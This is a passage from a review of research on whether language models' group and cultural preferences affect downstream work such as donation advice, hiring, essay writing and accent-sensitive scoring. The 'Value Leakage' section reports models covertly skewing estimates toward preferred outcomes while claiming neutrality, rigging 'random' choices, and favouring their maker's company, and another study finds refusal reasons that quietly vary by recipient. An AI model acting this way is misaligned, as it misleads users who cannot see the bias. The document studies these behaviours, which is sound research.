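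After the training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of test questions, up from 73.2%. Its political leaning also became visibly weaker. In open questions, it named the option with its highest utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the new preferences still guide what the model writes, but the support is weak because both figures are low.

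The experiment shows that fairly simple training can change forced choices on questions outside the training set. Mazeika and colleagues don't report repeating their test of how the model values lives in different countries on the retrained model, so the training's effect on the best-known bias in their paper is unknown. The assembly's members were Americans simulated by a language model, and any stereotypes in the simulation would pass into the retrained model. Even real American citizens would be an odd choice to judge how the value of a Nigerian life compares with that of an American one.

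Changing the training data can have unwanted effects. Naous and Xu found that models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse on single-token Arab items than models with medium ones, so a developer who adds Arabic text and expands the vocabulary to match could make recognition worse. Fine-tuning on one group can also disturb answers about others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* checks for this by retraining models on the invented people they imitate worst and then testing them on the rest.

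The claim that bias can't be removed is too strong if it refers to a model's answers on a given test, but more plausible if it refers to everything the model has learned. A developer who tested only what GPT-3.5 said openly about African Americans, and not how it judged their dialect, would have reported that the bias had been removed. A convincing removal study would retrain a model on one kind of question, then measure bias about the same group with ratings, stories and matched pairs not used in the training.

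## Task experiments: whether the judgments affect other work

Most people never ask a model which country has smarter people, so a low rating for Chad matters mainly if it affects something they do ask for, such as a grade, a shortlist or advice. Practical tasks like these, which a judgment could affect even though nobody asked for it, are called downstream tasks. The ratings alone don't show whether there is such an effect, because a language model's answers to two different prompts don't have to be consistent. A person who thinks little of a country will often be unfair to its citizens, but a model could rank nations by intelligence and still mark everyone's essays the same way.

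### What would show that a judgment carries over

Suppose a model rates Danish music above Ghanaian music and also writes better programme notes for a Danish concert than for a Ghanaian one. The judgment may have caused the difference in the notes, or the model may just have more information about Danish composers. A fairer test would keep the concert the same and change only whether the prompt says the ticket money will go to musicians in Denmark or in Ghana.

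Researchers also need to measure the judgment in a separate conversation, so they can check whether a model's own ranking predicts what it does in the task. Bai and colleagues didn't do this when they compared word pairings with task assignments. A gap between groups in the task alone can have many causes.

When a test finds no effect, researchers need a comparison that does produce one, to check that the test can detect it. If the people or programs scoring the essays can't tell a careful essay from a careless one, they will also miss any effect of the judgment. A strong correlation between judgment and behaviour may arise because both come from the same training text. To show that the judgment causes the behaviour, researchers have to change the judgment and see whether the behaviour changes.

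No study of cultures meets all of these conditions. The studies that come closest are mostly about charities, AI companies and leisure activities.

### From word association to rating a job candidate

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed a model's apparent identity and tested whether its associations and decisions changed. They started with the word-pairing test that Bai and colleagues had used for race and gender, with the names of AI models as labels. A score of 1 means a model wrote its own name after every positive word and its rival's name after every negative one, and 0.5 means no preference. Against Gemini, GPT-4o scored 0.98 on ChatGPT's public website but 0.53 through OpenAI's interface for programmers.

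The website probably adds an opening instruction, "You are ChatGPT", and the programmers' interface doesn't. When the researchers added such an instruction, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.94. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, the score fell to 0.002, which means that nearly all the positive words went to Gemini.

The researchers then asked for advice on three decisions: hiring a marketing manager, buying security software and using a medical chatbot. The job candidate had praised one AI model and dismissed another, and the software and the chatbot each ran on a particular model. GPT-4o gave these ratings on seven-point scales:

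| Rated by GPT-4o | Instruction says it is ChatGPT | Instruction says it is Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate who praises GPT | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| Candidate who praises Gemini | 4.98 | 5.12 |
| Medical chatbot running on GPT | 4.77 | 4.57 |
| Medical chatbot running on Gemini | 4.61 | 5.12 |

Across GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the option that matched the assigned identity got the higher rating in 20 of 24 comparisons, though the gaps were small. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference.

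This is good evidence that identity affects decisions as well as associations. It doesn't show that the association causes the decision, since the instruction could affect each separately. The strength of an association is also a poor predictor of the size of the effect on decisions. Gemini's association score against GPT was 0.99 when the instruction correctly identified it as Gemini, yet its ratings of the two versions of the security software were almost identical (5.80 and 5.79). Lehr and colleagues also cite research in which GPT-4o strongly linked men with male-dominated jobs but didn't systematically choose men for them.

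Researchers could try the same method on cultures. Haslett and colleagues have already assigned nationalities to models, so a next study could test whether a model assigned Ghanaian nationality both rates Ghanaian music higher and marks Ghanaian applicants more generously.

### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed models from two companies. They asked each model to choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, and separately to rank 36 of the recipients. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

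In new conversations, the models then advised a user which of two recipients to support. The ranking implied by their advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker evidence of transfer than the high correlations suggest, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are almost the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences. When they divided an imaginary $100,000 among the recipients, the correlation was slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.91.

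The refusals are more informative, because a model could refuse equally often for every recipient. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they had ranked low. In three of them, the stated reason also changed. When these three refused a choice involving the most preferred quarter of recipients, they called it a personal decision 96% to 99% of the time. For the least preferred quarter, they did so only 51% to 61% of the time, and most of the other refusals cited a need to stay neutral. A user who saw only one refusal couldn't have known that it depended on the recipient.

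Slama and colleagues also tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In one of the first two models, accuracy and preference had a correlation of 0.64, yet accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. A correlation measures how consistent a pattern is, so it can be high even when the difference is small, in this case about one extra correct answer in 170.

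On harder tasks, which involved web searches and computer security, preferences had no detectable effect. But these tests compared only the five most preferred recipients with the five least preferred. The 53 general research tasks, run five times for each recipient, give 1,325 runs per group. If half of the runs succeed and each is independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups is about

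$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{1325}}\approx0.038,$$

or 3.8 percentage points. That is six times the difference in the reading test. So the result counts against a large effect but could easily have missed a small one, as Slama and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether a favoured outcome makes a model work harder

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Zhou and Ackerman (2026), is the closest of these experiments to the work on exchange rates between lives. Zhou and Ackerman had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between saving various numbers of people of different religions and nationalities, between animal species, and between government policies. The utilities they fitted with Mazeika and colleagues' method predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting.

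Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write a text for a competition and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's ranking, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Three language models acted as judges and compared the two texts without seeing what the prize would fund. To check that the method could detect a difference, they repeated it with other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the judges preferred the text written under the condition named first, leaving out ties.

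| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured outcome or disfavoured outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort or no such request | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

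The 51.2% average has a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so it is consistent with no effect. Even the top of that interval would be a small effect. On the Elo scale that researchers use for country rankings, 53.6% corresponds to a gap of 25 points, while 76.8% corresponds to 208. A model that would trade many American lives for one Nigerian life on a questionnaire apparently doesn't write noticeably better to save Nigerians.

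The results for harmful causes complicate this conclusion, because they show that what the prize would fund can affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid supporting. Even after outright refusals were removed, the texts were worse than those written with no cause. But saving lives in a low-ranked country isn't harmful. A model could rank Americans last among nationalities and still treat saving them as a good outcome, and it would then have no reason to write a worse essay.

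The experiment also measures only quality. A low opinion of a country seems more likely to affect what a model writes about that country than how well it writes about something else. One participant in *Do LLMs have desires*, an online discussion of a similar essay-writing test, points out that it is hard to keep the situation realistic while telling a model that lives depend on its essay. The person replying agrees, but warns that researchers also have to avoid hinting at the behaviour they hope to see.

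### Answers that nobody can easily check

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects. They define value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer against the user's wishes, and call it covert if someone who believed the model's statements would think the answer was unbiased.

In their main test, the user asks for the most accurate estimate of something obscure, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a friend and they have a bet. If the estimate is above a threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Another version of the prompt swaps the causes. The threshold is the median of the estimates that the model gives without any bet, so an unaffected model should land on the good side half the time. If $p$ is the share of estimates on the good side, averaged over both versions,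 the bias is

$$\text{bias}=2(p-0.5).$$

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates led to the good donation. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, meaning 58% of its estimates did.

In one example, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the number of giraffe spots at less than 40 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model first estimated 54 million and said it should ignore the bet. It then lowered the number of spots per giraffe several times, which brought the total down to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million. Qwen models were also biased, but they often stated in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good side.

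This is strong evidence that the bet affects the answer, but it's less clear that the cause is the model's own values rather than a guess about what the user would like. The bias was at or near its highest when no charity was involved and an estimate on the losing side of the threshold meant the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked. When the estimate only decided which of them chose the charity, Claude models still leaned towards the user, though less. The opening instructions Claude normally gets on its public website often reduced the bias greatly, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

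Other tests measured whether models favour the company that made them. In one, a user has an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. Claude Fable 5 listed a paper on how employees can make their own jobs more meaningful in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user already worked there. It also described the same paper as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias in this test, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. A model that rates a country poorly could in principle show the same kind of bias when choosing real sources about that country.

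In the test that best meets the conditions for transfer, Betley and colleagues had models score 100 weekend activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they asked the models to pick one of two activities completely at random. The higher GPT-5.5 had scored an activity, the more often it picked it, with a correlation of 0.82. A tool that gave the exact time, which the model could have used as a source of random numbers, lowered the correlation only to 0.53. A coin-flipping tool lowered it to 0.14.

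One pair of Claude Opus 4.7's replies shows how its choices could stay biased even when it used the time to decide. The model had scored a hike up Mount Baldy at 73 and a nightclub at 20.5. In each reply, it looked at the time before deciding what the digits would mean, and it used a different rule each time, so that it picked the hike in both. The models may have been picking what they thought best for the user, since their scores for preference and user welfare were highly correlated, but preference usually explained the choices better.

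Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to contradict Zhou and Ackerman's result more directly than the giraffe experiment does, but persistence with a transfer is different from essay quality. The recipient is part of the transfer task, so a model that disapproves of the recipient can give up early because it disapproves of the task itself.

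### Political preferences and uneven help

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models for hidden political preferences using 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism. They asked the models to argue for and against each topic. A language model then scored whether the tone and framing matched within a pair, and whether the replies were equally direct and helpful. A tested model needs high scores on both, because it could get a good score for tone by hedging about everything, or one for helpfulness by writing propaganda for either side on request.

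GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistent tone and 76.3% for helpfulness. It listed ten harms when the researchers asked it to attack Christianity, but when they asked it to attack Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack on any religion and offered criticism of particular laws and movements instead. Either reply would be defensible alone, but the model didn't treat the two requests the same way.

The contrast shows unequal treatment, but not necessarily a lower opinion of Christians, because post-training that discouraged insults to a minority religion in the United States would produce the same pattern. The study also did not check whether models with stronger political preferences wrote less consistently.

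Phan and colleagues' training experiment is more relevant to transfer. They trained the small model Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts to treat opposing political topics alike, which raised its score for tone from 20.9% to 61.5% and for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. They then measured the model's exchange rates between lives, which the training hadn't covered. Mazeika and colleagues didn't report this check for the model they retrained.

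The exchange rates became more equal in all four categories, which were race, religion, political orientation and public figures. Their distance from equality on a logarithmic scale fell by 24% to 67%. Before the training, white people had the highest value of any racial group in the model's exchange rates, whereas the blogger Arctotherium found that they had the lowest in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

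Training on one kind of writing therefore changed a judgment that the training did not cover. This is some of the best evidence that the writing task and the judgment are connected, although it shows the task affecting the judgment rather than the reverse. The connection could be a general tendency to treat paired groups alike rather than an opinion about any one group.

### Why the results differ

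The experiments seem less contradictory when one compares what each task allowed the model to do.

| Task | Preference measured separately? | What limits the answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation advice (Slama and colleagues) | Yes | Nothing definite | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| "Random" choice of activity (Betley and colleagues) | Yes | Either option is acceptable | Correlation of 0.82 for GPT-5.5 without tools |
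| Giraffe spots and similar estimates (Betley and colleagues) | No | A true value that nobody can look up | Bias of 0.16 to about 0.8 in leading models |
| Reading questions (Slama and colleagues) | Yes | A correct answer | Less than one percentage point, in mixed directions |
| Competition texts (Zhou and Ackerman) | Yes | A standard of good writing | 51.2%, indistinguishable from chance |

Preferences had large effects on tasks where several answers were acceptable or nobody could check them, but little effect on tasks with a correct answer or a clear standard. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful outweighs the preferences in the latter tasks. Betley and colleagues add that it may be hard to train biased estimates and selections out of a model, because the bias can't be seen in a single reply.

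Similarity between the question and the task matters too. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. Preferences measured with established questionnaires didn't consistently predict how the models played. A statistical model fitted to their play in one game did help to predict their play in the others, so the questionnaires' poor predictions don't mean that the models played randomly. A researcher who wants to know how a model marks essays may therefore learn more from how it marks job applications than from its opinions.

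Another likely reason is the size of the contrast. Saving people in one country and saving people in another are both good causes, so they differ much less than a good cause and a harmful one. GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities disappeared when it could choose "No preference", and preferences that weak may not affect an essay. Zhou and Ackerman's results fit this explanation, since the harmful causes did lower the quality of the texts.

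How much the models reasoned doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Slama and colleagues found strong effects on advice when they kept reasoning to a minimum, and Betley and colleagues found strong effects in models that reasoned at length.

One could test these explanations with a single model and a single ranking of countries. The model would advise a donor choosing between two countries, make numerical estimates that determine which country gets a donation, and write essays for prizes that go to one country or the other. If the explanations are right, the ranking should predict the advice well, the estimates less well, and the quality of the essays hardly at all.

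### Hiring

Audits of practical work usually compare how a model treats members of different groups, often without checking what it says about those groups.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined hiring decisions. Earlier tests had suggested that a short instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias, but Karvonen and Marks found that the instruction stopped working once the prompts contained realistic details about the hiring situation. In every model and scenario where bias emerged, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Betley and colleagues add that the models' written reasoning didn't mention the bias.

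Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal states. They identified directions that correlate with race and gender, and fixed each hidden state's position along those directions. In its general form, with $v$ as a direction of length one and $c$ as a constant, the edit is

$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v+c\,v.$$

The middle term removes the component of the hidden state $h$ along $v$, and the last term replaces it with the same value for every candidate. For example, if $v$ points along the first axis and $c=1$, then candidates at $(3,4)$ and $(-2,4)$ both move to $(1,4)$. The second number, which in this example holds all other information about the candidates, doesn't change.

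The edits typically reduced the bias to under 1%, and always below 2.5%, while the models mostly kept their performance on other work. The researchers found the directions using simple artificial data, but the edits still worked in the realistic prompts. Removing the information changed the decisions, so the models were evidently using race and gender, or something closely related to them.

The audit shows that an implicit stance affected how the models treated candidates. It favoured women and Black people, contrary to the usual expectation of discrimination against them. The audit doesn't show why. The models may have learned more favourable associations with these candidates, or post-training may have taught them to compensate for discrimination. Some of the exchange rates that Arctotherium reported also favour these groups, but similar results in different models are weak evidence of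 a common cause.

Researchers at the University of Washington had found nearly the opposite in 2024. They had three language models rank résumés, and the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. The models never favoured Black male names over white male ones. These percentages measure how often a preference appeared, not how strong it was. Still, the disagreement about direction is too large to be due to chance. The models and the tasks both differed, and researchers would need to test the same models on both tasks to learn which matters more. For now, neither another model's bias nor the history of human discrimination is a sound basis for inferring a model's bias in hiring.

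The journalist Ryan General (2026) reports in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* that a Stanford-led team studied assessments from another hiring platform, pymetrics. The team found that about 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if the tool had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected racial group for each position. Earlier audits missed this because they combined all the positions. The following invented example shows how combining positions can hide such a difference.

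| | Group X selected | Group Y selected |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| Job 2 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Both jobs | 100 of 400 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

Group Y does worse in both jobs, but the totals are equal because more of its members applied for the job with the higher selection rate. The pymetrics audit found only an unequal outcome. The applicants were different people with different results. General doesn't describe the tool as a language model, and nothing indicates that it contains any judgment about Asians.

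### Accents and essays

Speech gives a model a clue to a person's origin that is hard to remove. The journalist Kurt Schlosser reports in *Accent bias* (2026) that University of Washington researchers found models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores in interviews and tests than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script.

Because the script is identical, this is close to a matched-pair test, and the difference can't come from the content of the answers. Content is mostly what should count in a job interview. In a test of spoken English, a score could reasonably depend on how easy a speaker is to understand, although that doesn't make every accent penalty fair.

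The models might also mishear some speakers more often, which would lower their scores without any judgment of the speakers. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) measured how often two voice models answered spoken questions correctly. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 was right 93.8% of the time for General American speakers, 91.2% for speakers of Indian English and 88.1% for speakers with a Mandarin accent. Its error rate was nearly twice as high for the last group as for the first. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live showed a similar pattern. Such a gap is unequal service, but it is not in itself a value judgment. An accent study could distinguish mishearing from judgment by giving the model a correct transcript with each recording. If the gap in interview scores then closed, mishearing would be the likely cause. If it remained, the model would be giving lower scores because of the accent.

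Accent can also affect what a model says to someone. *VIBE* (2026) measures how much audio models' responses vary between speakers with different accents. On recordings of 24 people reading aloud, the average score was 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for reviews of job candidates. The gap may exist because post-training dealt with hiring more thoroughly than with everyday advice, or because advice leaves a model more freedom, as in the donation experiments. A higher score means that responses differed more between accents, not necessarily that some speakers got worse advice.

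*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that language models gave worse advice to speakers with some accents. When a language model scored each reply from 1 to 5, accent had no clear effect overall, partly because so many replies scored 3. When it compared two replies directly, those to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. But 88% of the comparisons on respectfulness were ties. A check for rude replies would therefore have missed the difference, because the models were polite even to the speakers they helped less.

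*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) used an open model to mark essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The test's makers had sorted the writers into three broad bands of ability. Within the same band, writers with European first languages got higher scores than those with East Asian ones, and the order of the languages was much the same in all three bands. The lower scores made the model more accurate for weak East Asian writers but less accurate for some strong ones, whom it placed in the middle band.

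The gap might reflect bias, a real difference in quality, or both. The bands are wide, and East Asian writers could be nearer the bottom of each one. The model may also have marked down ways of organising an argument that are common among speakers of certain languages. To show that the model judges the writers themselves, researchers would have to give it the same essay twice, once with a note that the author's first language is German and once with a note that it is Korean, and find a gap in the scores. If the gap appears only with real essays, it could come from a judgment about style, which still puts some people at a disadvantage.

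The same distinction applies to recommendations of music, books and travel destinations, which were Kruspe's main concern. Liu and colleagues asked models for scores when seeking advice on universities and destinations, so the judgment was the task itself. To find an unrequested judgment, one could give a model short descriptions of unfamiliar songs, ask for a party playlist, and change only the country on each label. If songs dropped out of the playlist when their labels changed from "Denmark" to "Ghana", the model would be choosing by country rather than by what it knew about the songs. A shortage of Ghanaian songs in an ordinary playlist could have either cause.

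### Effects on people

A biased recommendation does harm only if a person or an automated system acts on it. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI systems. The candidates were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Participants showed little bias without recommendations, but mirrored the AI's bias when they received them. The researchers controlled how biased the recommendations were, so the experiment is direct evidence that bias in an AI's recommendations can cause bias in people's decisions.

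People don't follow AI advice in every setting. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much to give to charity. They gave an average of £25.80 after advice from a language model, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. The interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less with AI advice to £1 more, so the advice may still have reduced donations.

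The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. The participants who got advice on donations had already named a sum, and that sum strongly predicted their final decision. Someone choosing between similar strangers for a job has less reason to prefer either one, so a recommendation can easily change the choice. Political views may be harder to influence than hiring choices but easier than donations. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment with 935 voters, in which short conversations with language models reduced stated support for Donald Trump among about 20% of his supporters.

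Models can also influence people who aren't looking for advice. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. The suggestions could reflect the large share of Western text in the training data rather than a negative judgment of Indian writing. The result is the same for a writer who accepts them, and the finished text may later become training data for another model.
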